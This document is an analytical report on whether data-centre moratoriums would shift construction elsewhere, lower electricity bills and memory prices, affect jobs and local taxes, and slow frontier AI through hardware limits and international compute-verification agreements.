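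Other miners stayed in China and hid. The country's reported hashrate fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers it unlikely that miners rebuilt so much capacity in one month. It thinks many had never stopped and had used VPNs to make their machines appear to be abroad. If so, some of the mining counted as leakage in August was still in China.

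The ban had a lasting effect inside China, though a smaller one than the government wanted. China had about 14% of the world's bitcoin mining in October 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025), and 12% in 2026, according to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026).

Cryptocurrency-mining equipment is much easier to relocate than an AI data centre. A mining site costs about $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt, compared with $8 million to $15 million for AI infrastructure, according to CoinShares figures cited by Frances (2026) in *Bitcoin News Today*. Miners can put their machines in containers next to a cheap power source and switch them off when electricity runs short. AI companies usually need near-continuous power, and training a large model takes thousands of accelerators joined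 by very fast links. These requirements also make AI harder to run secretly at the small, scattered sites that Chinese miners used.

But China banned machines that were already running, while most American moratoriums affect only projects that developers haven't started. Moving a planned project costs much less than moving one that has been built. The mining ban is therefore a better guide to what might happen if a government closed existing data centres than to what a pause on permits will do.

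### Which AI work can move?

A company can move its computing elsewhere and still serve the same users. Qu and colleagues modelled what would happen if developers could build new data centres wherever power, water, land and fibre were available, and send computing work there. They found that 10–15% of the world's data-centre capacity would still be waiting for power in 2030 if developers relied on local grid expansion and on-site generation. Relocation could bring more than 95% of that delayed capacity into service.

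The result depends on how long users can wait for a reply. The model divides computing work into three groups:

- Fully flexible work can run anywhere and at different times of day. The model puts 25% of the work on AI-type servers in this group. Much AI training belongs here because no user is waiting for the result.
- Work that must stay local includes the control of robots, real-time machine vision and safety-critical autonomous systems. The model assumes that this is 5% of all computing.
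- Everything else, or about 70% of AI-type work, can move as long as a request and its reply take no more than 100 milliseconds.

The 100-millisecond limit allows a data centre to be about 7,900 km away, farther than New York is from Paris. The model assumes that processing takes 5 milliseconds, which leaves 95 for the journey, that a round trip through fibre takes 0.01 milliseconds per kilometre, and that cables run 20% longer than a straight line. A 50-millisecond limit would cut the distance to 3,750 km but would strand only about 3% more of the delayed capacity. By the same arithmetic, moving a data centre 50 km from Singapore into Johor adds 0.6 milliseconds.

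In the model, most relocated capacity leaves the United States and Europe. Canada receives 47% of it if AI grows slowly but only 29% if AI grows quickly, because suitable Canadian sites start to run out. Moving is also cheaper than staying and building a private power plant. In the slow-growth case, construction costs $9.60 per watt instead of $17.70, which would save about $800 million on a 100 MW data centre, excluding accelerators.

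These results are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The model finds the cheapest arrangement for the whole world, whereas real developers compete with each other and have incomplete information. It doesn't account for national security or restrictions on moving data across borders, and it sets no explicit limit on fibre capacity. It also covers grid delays, not moratoriums. But distances would be the same under a moratorium, so the need to be near users would keep very little AI work in a town, a state or even a small country.

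### Power, chips and labour

The places that receive displaced projects also have limits. Kazakhstan's cryptocurrency-mining boom peaked in October 2021, and then repeated power cuts and an internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. Fitch now expects data-centre growth in Singapore and Johor to depend more on available infrastructure than on demand.

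When power is scarce in the receiving place, an incoming project can displace one already waiting for a connection. Suppose Johor can connect 300 MW a year and already has 300 MW of applicants. If a 100 MW project arrives from Singapore and gets a connection, 100 MW of other projects must wait. Someone following the Singapore project would see 100% leakage, although total construction in Johor that year hasn't changed. Measuring leakage project by project can therefore overstate it.

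New power supply takes much longer to build than a data centre. Qu and colleagues estimate that a very large data centre takes one to two years to build and a new transmission line takes four to eight. On-site gas plants only partly solve this problem, because buyers now wait years for key turbine parts.

A shortage of accelerators has the opposite effect and can make leakage nearly complete. Suppose that chipmakers deliver enough accelerators in a year to fill 10 GW of data centres, and that developers have 12 GW of buildings ready:

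- If a halt removes 1 GW of buildings, 11 GW remain and companies can still install every accelerator. The halt changes where the computing takes place but doesn't reduce it.
- If halts remove 3 GW, only 9 GW remain. Accelerators that would have filled 1 GW must wait or go into older buildings.

Small halts may not change total computing at all, while a large one reduces it only after companies have filled the spare buildings. In 2026 both memory and grid connections were scarce, and a company's contracts and locations probably determined which shortage held it back.

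Construction labour is a bigger obstacle to moving projects abroad than to moving them within a country. Electricians and cooling specialists can drive from North Carolina to Virginia, but they usually need a visa to work in Canada or the Gulf. A halt can speed up construction elsewhere in the same country by freeing skilled crews. That effect will be small for most American moratoriums, because they let crews finish the projects they are already working on.

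### Local, national and worldwide limits

Town and county halts are the easiest to escape, because a developer can often keep the same utility and workers, and nearly the same fibre route. Residents may get no relief on their electricity bills if the data centre moves across the county line and joins the same grid.

A state halt forces developers to move projects farther, but they have plenty of alternatives within the United States. Texas and Virginia already have far larger pipelines than New York. Their grids couldn't absorb all of New York's projects at once, but most of those projects would never have been built anyway. A pause in Texas or Virginia would be harder to offset, and pausing both at once would be harder still.

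A national American halt would probably leak much less in its first few years. The United States accounts for about 45% of data centres' electricity use worldwide, and no other country could quickly supply power for that much growth. American companies would still look to build in Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf, as in the model by Qu and colleagues, unless the halt came with a ban on hardware exports like the one in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Leakage would rise as other countries built power plants and transmission lines for the displaced projects.

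A local halt could raise pollution through leakage even if it reduced total construction. Cambridge's researchers cite work suggesting that China's ban worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint because miners moved to places with dirtier power. In the model by Qu and colleagues, moving capacity from the United States to Canada cuts emissions by 54 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while moving it from Europe to North Africa adds 17 million. A government that wants a halt for climate reasons therefore needs to know which grid the displaced data centres would use.

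Under a worldwide limit, developers could not move construction to another country, so they could get around the limit only by hiding capacity or exploiting gaps in the rules. If an international agreement left out even a few countries with ample power and access to accelerators, some construction would still move there, and those countries would gain more from staying out as the others tightened their limits.

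## What would a halt do to electricity bills and chip prices?

A halt to new data centres would probably lower electricity bills where power is scarce, but much of the saving would come years later. Memory chips would get cheaper only if cloud companies cut their orders and chipmakers didn't respond by cancelling factories.

### Why new demand can raise or lower bills

A utility has to pay for its power plants, lines and substations however much electricity it sells. Suppose these fixed costs are $1 billion a year and the utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh), so each MWh carries $100 of fixed cost. A data centre that draws a steady 114 MW would buy another 1 million MWh a year:

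- If the existing equipment can serve it, the utility spreads $1 billion over 11 million MWh, and the charge falls to $91.
- If the utility needs new equipment that costs $150 million a year, the charge rises to $105.
- If the utility commits to that equipment and a halt then stops the data centre, the remaining customers pay $115.

In this example, the data centre lowers other customers' bills as long as its equipment costs less than $100 million a year. The example leaves out the price of the electricity itself, which can rise for everyone if growing demand forces a grid to run more expensive plants.

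The best evidence that growth in electricity use could lower bills comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, found that prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where electricity use grew more. That doesn't prove that growth held prices down, because large users also choose states with cheap power. The study period also ended before the steepest price increases in the eastern United States reached customers in June 2025.

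The consulting firm Brattle similarly argues in its slides, *The Role of Load Growth in Electricity Price Trends*, that future users can lower everyone's rates if they make fuller use of the existing grid, for example with help from local batteries that supply power at busy times. Brattle modelled what utilities could achieve, and a data centre that adds to peak demand on a full grid wouldn't have the same effect.

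The slides also showed that American retail prices had on average kept pace with inflation, though states differed widely. An analyst at the property research firm CoStar told Getlen that prices had risen 7% a year above inflation over the last four or five years. But he also said they had gone from about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour to nearly 20. Growth of 7% a year for five years would take 15 cents to 21 even without inflation, so his 7% probably already includes it.

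### What data centres cost customers in PJM

The strongest evidence for higher bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio. PJM pays power plants for the electricity they produce and, separately, for promising to be available when demand peaks. It buys these promises, called capacity, at auctions it normally holds three years ahead, based on forecast demand.

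The price in PJM's capacity auction rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting June 2024 to $269.92 the next year, and has stayed between $325 and $334 since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). A price cap kept it from going higher.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates that the latest auction, which cost $16.4 billion, would have cost $6.3 billion less without data centres. The last four auctions together would have cost $29.4 billion, or 46%, less. The trade outlet Utility Dive reported these figures in July 2026.

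Customers don't pay all of those sums, because some suppliers own power plants or have separate contracts that protect them from the auction price (PJM, 2026). The monitor also assumes that the same power plants would have been on offer with fewer data centres. Over several years, owners might have closed more old plants, and prices would then have fallen by less than the monitor estimates.

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) estimates that data centres added $11.11 per MWh (1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour) to wholesale electricity costs in the first half of 2026 by raising capacity prices. A household that used 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more each month if its supplier passed on the full amount.

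Data centres weren't the only reason bills rose. Wholesale power cost $38.34 per MWh more than a year earlier, and $23.47 of that increase came from energy prices, which rose largely because of fuel costs and congested transmission lines. Data centres probably added to the congestion, but the monitor's $11.11 excludes any effect on energy or transmission costs.

High prices have so far attracted few new power plants, although they are meant to encourage construction. Only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity sold in the latest auction, according to Power Magazine. In the previous auction, 774 MW of such capacity took part, while PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by 5,250 MW, nearly all of it from data centres. New Jersey's investigation attributes the shortfall to investors' uncertainty about how many of the planned data centres will open and whether PJM might change the market's rules. New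 plants also face a long wait for a grid connection. The average time from request to operation had reached almost five years by 2024, according to research by the energy non-profit RMI, cited by Getlen.

### When would a halt lower bills?

A halt could affect most of what data centres add to capacity costs, because PJM buys capacity for sites that aren't finished yet. In the auction for the year starting June 2027, unfinished sites accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that PJM's market monitor attributed to data centres, Utility Dive reported. But many of those sites are already under construction, and a pause on permits wouldn't stop them.

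The savings would also come late. In its annual report for 2025, the monitor called the effect of data centres "irreversible" and said customers would pay for it through May 2028, according to Utility Dive. The July auction has since set capacity prices through May 2029. A halt that began in January 2027 could lower energy prices before then if fewer data centres opened, but most of the savings on capacity would have to come from later auctions.

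PJM would also have to remove the blocked projects from its forecast. In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, warning that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Granting that request would protect households without stopping any construction, provided that data centres then found their own power.

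A small halt might not lower the capacity price, because a cap already holds it below the level the auction would otherwise have set. Without the cap, the price for the year starting June 2027 would have been $529.80 instead of $333.44, according to Calpine Solutions' *PJM's 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025). Demand would have had to fall enough to cut the uncapped price by 37% before customers saw any change. PJM's latest auction also fell about 6.8 GW short of its capacity target, so the first few gigawatts of cancelled data centres would make blackouts less likely before they made electricity cheaper.

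The capacity price was the same throughout PJM in July, so moving a project from Virginia to Ohio would not change any household's capacity charge. A halt across all of PJM would prevent such moves from undermining it, but the 13 states would have to act together or Congress would have to impose it.

Virginia has the most to gain from a halt because it expects so much growth. Its legislature's research body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), estimated that unconstrained demand for power would double within ten years, mainly because of data centres. Getlen reported that the new infrastructure would probably raise costs for all customers. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) forecast that a typical household served by Dominion, the state's largest utility, would pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation. A lasting limit might prevent that increase,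 but a one-year pause would delay only some of the growth and save much less.

Growth puts more strain on some grids than on others. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, divided the demand they expect from six companies' data centres in 2030 by each region's generating capacity. They treat a ratio above 0.25 as a sign that a region may need new transmission lines or backup plants:

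- Ireland comes close to 0.5, and Oregon is also above 0.25.
- Virginia, Nebraska and Washington State fall between 0.2 and 0.3.
- Texas and Japan stay below 0.1.

On these figures, blocking a data centre in Oregon would relieve the grid more than blocking one of the same size in Texas. The index doesn't measure bills, though, and it may understate the strain in Texas, where Cleanview counted 95 developers with planned projects. A Meta employee co-wrote the study, and Meta is one of the six companies.

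A halt can raise bills if it comes after grid operators and utilities have committed money to supply data centres. The grid operator PJM has already bought capacity for data centres it expects to be running in 2028, and customers will owe that money whether or not the buildings open. Utilities that have ordered transformers or started building power lines face the same problem. Georgia lets its main utility set minimum bills for new customers above 100 MW, which protects households if a project shrinks. But a developer whose project the state had halted might argue that it no longer owed the minimum.

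A halt is most likely to save electricity customers money if it blocks projects on a crowded grid before anyone has bought equipment for them. On a grid with spare capacity, it could raise household bills by turning away data centres that would have shared the fixed costs.

### Would memory get cheaper?

An American halt would free up memory only if cloud companies ordered less of it. They need most of their memory when they fill a building with servers, so a pause on permits in early 2027 would have little effect on orders until 2028 or later. A halt on construction could reduce orders within months, although the companies would still owe money under their take-or-pay contracts. They could also install the memory in older buildings or abroad.

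If orders fell, chipmakers could probably switch wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM fairly easily. By June 2026 they could credibly threaten to do so if AI companies refused their prices, according to TrendForce research in Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. Servers and PCs also use much the same DDR5 chips, but phone memory is a different product, so phone makers might wait longer for extra supply.

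When one large buyer gives up memory, another can take it before it reaches consumers. TrendForce found that Chinese cloud companies cut their server DRAM orders from early in the fourth quarter of 2026, and that North American cloud companies took most of what they gave up. A halt in the United States would restrict those North American companies, so more of the memory should reach other buyers, though cloud companies elsewhere would still compete with PC makers for it.

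American policy was already affecting forecasts by then. UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* describes two scenarios for contract prices that TrendForce published on November 27. TrendForce said chip buyers and suppliers were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028, partly because the midterm elections might slow data-centre construction. They also worried that Nvidia might lend less to neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI computing, and that new American export controls would reduce demand in Asia.

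In the base scenario, prices rise more slowly through 2027, may level off in the second half of that year, and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In the pessimistic scenario for chipmakers, server makers cut orders further, companies along the supply chain run down their stocks, neoclouds invest less, and the US government tightens export controls again. Prices then start to fall in the last quarter of 2027.

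| Forecast | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, base | Smaller increases, possibly flat from July | Prices fall from the first quarter |
| TrendForce, pessimistic | Prices start to fall in the fourth quarter | Larger falls |
| GF Securities, most likely case | Up 9% by mid-year, then flat | Price halves, from $16 to $8 per gigabyte |
| Micron (fiscal years) | Supply tighter than in 2026 | Supply tighter than in 2026 |

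Both TrendForce scenarios combine an expectation of more cautious policy after the elections with several other causes. TrendForce doesn't estimate how much each contributes, so neither scenario is a forecast of what a halt would do. New factories would also push prices down in 2028, so a fall in prices that year wouldn't by itself show that moratoriums had caused it.

Prices would also fall from a higher level. Nine days before it published the scenarios, TrendForce had forecast that prices would rise by 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% in successive quarters of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, these increases would make memory 8% to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than a year earlier, so prices would then have to fall by 8% to 24% to return to their level at the end of 2026.

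The investment firm GF Securities expects a much larger fall. TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* reports that in the firm's most likely case the contract price halves in 2028, though the fall could be from 25% to 75%. If the price halved, the memory in a 32 GB PC would cost its maker $256 instead of $512. But TechRadar was sceptical about the largest falls. Retail prices also take longer to drop than contract prices, and Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* predicts that consumers will wait at least several months for lower prices.

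The chipmakers disagree that relief is near. Micron's chief executive said in late September that the market would be markedly tighter in fiscal 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. Digitec's *Trendforce* points out that both companies spoke before the latest signs of caution were clear, and were describing all memory, including HBM, whereas TrendForce was forecasting prices for ordinary DRAM. Chips can stay scarce while prices stop rising, but Micron's claim about 2028 is harder to reconcile with falling prices that year, so at least one of these forecasts is probably wrong.

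### The risk that chipmakers cancel factories

A halt that lowers chipmakers' expected sales also gives them a reason to build fewer factories. Suppose factories make 100 units of memory a year, of which data centres take 55 and everyone else gets 45. New factories are due to raise output to 150, and without a halt data centres would take 95, leaving 55 for everyone else.

If a halt keeps data centres at 55 units and every factory opens, other buyers get 95. But if chipmakers respond by cancelling 40 units of new output, other buyers get 55, the same as without the halt. If the halt then ended, they would be worse off, because data centres would again want 95 of only 110 units, and prices would have to rise until some buyers gave up.

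Chipmakers probably won't cancel on that scale in the next two years. Many of the factories due by 2028 are already under construction, and some customers have helped pay for them. Even with its more cautious view of demand, TrendForce expects DRAM supply to grow markedly through 2028. Chipmakers are more likely to cancel factories planned for 2029 or later, or to leave machines out of finished buildings.

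The length of the halt would affect whether chipmakers build new factories. A chipmaker that expects a one-year pause can keep building, because most of the lost orders should return before a new factory opens. Under an open-ended halt, like the one in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, a cautious company might wait because it wouldn't know when demand would recover. Long-term contracts with phone and PC companies would reduce the risk, since a chipmaker could finance a factory on their orders instead of those from data centres.

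### What would happen to cloud and AI prices?

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of a moratorium on the price of AI services. A local halt should have almost no effect, because AI companies sell the same service across the country and can run most of the work elsewhere. A customer in New York, for example, wouldn't pay more because of New York's pause.

A national halt would limit the total amount of computing for sale, so companies would raise prices, reduce free use or make users wait. A pause on permits would take a few years to cause this, since the 58 GW of data centres already under construction would nearly double American capacity. The federal bill would stop that construction too, so the shortage could begin within months. Cloud customers such as hospitals and online shops might also pay more if they shared buildings with AI companies or competed for the same servers.

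Cheaper memory would offset some of this. TrendForce expects the largest cloud companies' capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027, and the share spent on DRAM and flash memory to rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, memory spending would therefore rise from $47 to $102 in 2027, while spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48. Much of the increase in memory spending reflects higher prices.

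If memory prices halved, a company could buy the equipment it had planned for 2027 for about a third less. But a halt might prevent it from installing that equipment. With too few servers to meet demand, the owners of existing data centres could charge what customers were willing to pay and keep much of the saving as profit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already own many data centres, so a national halt could help them against newer rivals that have not built any.

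A threatened halt can also raise costs before it blocks any construction. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that moratoriums and new restrictions could weaken the credit of data-centre projects, Utility Dive reported. Lenders would then charge developers more, and developers would try to recover the extra cost by raising rents.

### Jobs and local taxes

Data centres employ far more people during construction than after they open. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre in Virginia takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Once open, it employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors.

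Both sides quote figures that are easy to misread. JLARC estimates that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia and adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, according to Getlen. The jobs include construction workers and suppliers' employees, and most of the benefit comes from construction. If Virginia stopped approving data centres, nearly all permanent staff would keep their jobs, but construction work would decline as crews finished the approved projects.

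A county that loses a typical data-centre project gives up about 50 permanent jobs. Its electricians may lose no work if the developer builds in the next county instead. Under a national halt they would have to find other work, and some could, because power plants and chip factories need many of the same trades.

The county can't recover the tax revenue so easily. Virginia's local governments tax both the buildings and the computers inside them, and a large data centre holds very expensive computers but adds no pupils to the local schools. In the five localities that JLARC studied, data centres provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. A county at the top of that range could pay for services that its neighbours can't afford, but would face a large budget shortfall if the industry shrank.

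A pause on new permits wouldn't remove the tax revenue a county already collects from data centres. But that revenue depends on owners replacing their computers, because a server's taxable value falls as it ages. Within a few years, the federal bill's ban on upgrades could therefore reduce the income of counties that depend on this tax, even if no data centres closed.

States have less to lose than counties because many of them give up tax revenue to attract the industry. Virginia, for example, exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on their equipment. New York has only nine large data centres, so it has little existing revenue at stake. Its risk is losing future projects. Nina Roket, a property lawyer, told Getlen that developers who can't tell what the new rules will require may lose their financing and choose another state for a project that takes years to plan.

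## Would limits on computing hardware slow dangerous AI?

Limits on hardware would probably slow the development of the most capable AI systems, but a halt on new data centres is one of the weaker limits. Companies could keep training stronger models on the accelerators they already own, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each one.

### Why limit hardware?

Supporters of limits argue that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes too many accelerators to do in secret. They add that few companies make accelerators, so governments could control the supply.

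The point about supply is well supported. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make HBM, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that tracking new chips is much easier than tracking those already sold.

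Frontier training also needs a lot of hardware. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a pro-pause research group estimate that training a model well beyond OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

The weakest part of the case for hardware limits is the assumption that they would hold back AI capability. Better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, an equally capable one should take 10²⁴ in just over two years. AI would therefore keep improving even if the world's stock of hardware stopped growing, unless the freeze also slowed research into algorithms.

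### How much research would a cap stop?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested whether limits on computing hardware would slow the development of dangerous AI. He catalogued 36 techniques used in the main training stage of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each technique, he used the original paper to work out the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many techniques would have fitted under various caps.

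Many of the 36 techniques would easily have fitted within the limit. Google's researchers developed the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, on one machine with eight GPUs. Together those GPUs had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022 that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. Developing nine of the techniques took a negligible number of operations, though some of the nine needed many chips at once. Testing one method of spreading a model across processors required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

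Barnett found that even a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half the techniques, as would capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This result was inconvenient for Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to frontier AI.

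The study leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the unpublished work of private companies, so a cap might stop more than the study suggests. But researchers under a cap would also waste less computing and let experiments run longer, so it might stop less. Barnett also didn't measure how much each technique improved the models, so half the techniques may not account for half the progress.

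Caps on computing hardware may have more effect in future. The hardware used for new techniques has roughly doubled in speed each year. If that continues, the median technique in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

### Buildings, training runs and ownership

A halt on construction limits the hardware that companies can install later, but they can still use what they already have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A training run with 500,000 chips would use 2.5% of them.

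A company short of new data centres could also move accelerators from serving customers to training. Suppose it uses 45% of its computing for customers, 50% for research on stronger models and 5% for safety research. Moving 20 percentage points from customers to research on stronger models would give it 40% more computing for that research. A halt to construction might therefore reduce the supply of AI services before it slowed training.

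A long national halt would still have some effect. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company whose computing doubles every six months and whose research speed is proportional to the square root of its computing. If a halt froze that company's hardware for a year, it would end the year with a quarter of the computing it expected, and its research would run at half the expected speed. Real halts would do less, because most let builders finish current projects and some new projects would move abroad, as they did from Singapore to Johor.

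A limit on training runs restricts how owners use their hardware. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause all training and modification of AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new federal department had issued safety rules, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an opinion piece that opposes the bill. Developers could keep building data centres to run existing models, so residents near proposed sites and people buying memory might see no benefit.

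The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also called in September for regulation to slow the training of new models, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Slower training is also compatible with building more data centres.

A limit on ownership or production restricts the chips themselves. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues that a moratorium on data centres "isn't enough" for this reason. He and 26 other researchers propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips that can only run approved models. Owners would gradually retire their existing accelerators. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judged that inference-only hardware still needed significant work before anyone could use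 it this way.

Barnett and his co-authors also describe a simpler plan, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival countries could check it easily, because they would only have to confirm that certain factories had stopped. But advanced chip factories also make processors for phones and PCs, so closing whole factories would make consumer electronics scarcer.

### Thresholds in proposed agreements

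Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and ways to verify them. Four set compute thresholds:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025)
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues
- *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues
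- *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre

The other four concentrate on verification. The table converts limits on hardware speed into approximate numbers of H100s.

| Proposal | Training run needs approval or a licence above | Training run banned above | Hardware needs monitoring or a licence above | Hardware speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 16 H100s | No limit given |
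| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No limit given | 10²⁵ operations | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |

The highest limits allow training runs a thousand times larger than the lowest. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit. Their proposal would let people keep using those models but ban large amounts of further training.

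The proposed limits on hardware and training support each other. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a group with an unmonitored cluster that size could break the ban only very slowly. Larger clusters could stay in private hands, but only at declared sites open to inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

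Even these thresholds would leave room for a lot of algorithmic research. All 36 techniques in Barnett's catalogue used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, and 24 of them used fewer than 10²². Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances general AI, and enforce the ban with interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Monitoring them would still be far more intrusive than inspecting buildings.

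### Could inspectors find the chips?

Inspectors would have to watch known data centres, track new chips and find any hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think current methods could handle the known sites and new chips. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and in the worst case inspectors could cut a building's power.

The main problem with limiting hardware is that chips can be hidden. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because sites that large need unusually large cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

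Better algorithms make hardware limits harder to enforce every year. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 H100s now and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it will need about 120 in four years. Satellites would then be of little use for finding so few chips, and inspectors would depend on records of who bought each one.

Those records have large gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Krueger claims governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips, which would leave at most about 20,000 outside their control.

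If it takes hundreds of thousands of chips to surpass today's most capable AI, 20,000 hidden chips would pose little immediate danger, but a million might be enough if one organisation controlled them. Governments can demand sales records that Epoch AI can't see, so they could probably produce a more accurate count than the public one. Krueger's figure still looks optimistic if some governments helped to hide chips.

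### Would China pull ahead?

Lacalle (2026) argues in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* that a lack of advanced chips holds China back, while power shortages and political opposition hold back the United States. According to Lacalle, an American moratorium would add to the United States' difficulties while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

The objection is strong against a long halt by one country but weaker against a short one. American companies would keep their existing accelerators, and the United States has many more than China. Lacalle says about 10% of the AI computing added since 2022 went to China. Epoch AI attributes even less to China, at 1.12 million chips or about 5.5% of the total, although China may also hold some chips whose owners are unknown.

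A halt on training would use up the lead faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes a rival six months behind that learns much of what it knows from the leader. In that scenario, the rival has less and less to copy once the leader stops, so it takes 12 months to catch up. Both periods are short compared with the years that many supporters of a pause want.

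Their usual reply is an agreement that binds both countries. In Gan's model, hardware would matter even then. If both sides stop training but keep adding chips, a country that secretly resumes can advance faster, which leaves the other less time to respond. The time the rival needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends this period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

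Gan presents these numbers as illustrations based on assumed payoffs. But growth in computing shortens the response time in the model, so an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer than one that covered only training.

### Hardware that builds up during a pause

A pause on training may achieve less than its length suggests if companies keep installing accelerators and use them all when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the growth rates for a worked example. At full speed, a company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Suppose it pauses for a year at the start:

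- Its computing quadruples during the pause, so its research then runs twice as fast at any given level of capability.
- It finishes the remaining work in about 11 months instead of 18.
- The year-long pause therefore delays the final model by only about five months.

Freezing the company's hardware during the pause would preserve the full year's delay. The government could instead limit how much computing the company uses for research after the pause. In Gan's model, a company that starts a year late can repeat its original pace with one-eighth of its computing instead of half, and use the rest for customers or safety work.

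The hardwired pause is meant to avoid the problem by limiting new hardware to inference-only chips. Companies could expand their services, but they couldn't use the new chips for training when the pause ended. Chip factories could still switch back to making accelerators, so training would speed up again over the following years.

Potential AI progress builds up during a halt on data-centre construction, because algorithms continue to improve and developers can prepare sites and finance for when the halt ends. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same data centres could do the work of nine times as much hardware after two years. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to lift the halt gradually.

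### Hardware for safety research

Researchers who test AI models or try to make them safer need accelerators too. A halt on data-centre construction doesn't reserve any for them, and a company short of computing power could cut safety work before it cuts work that brings in money.

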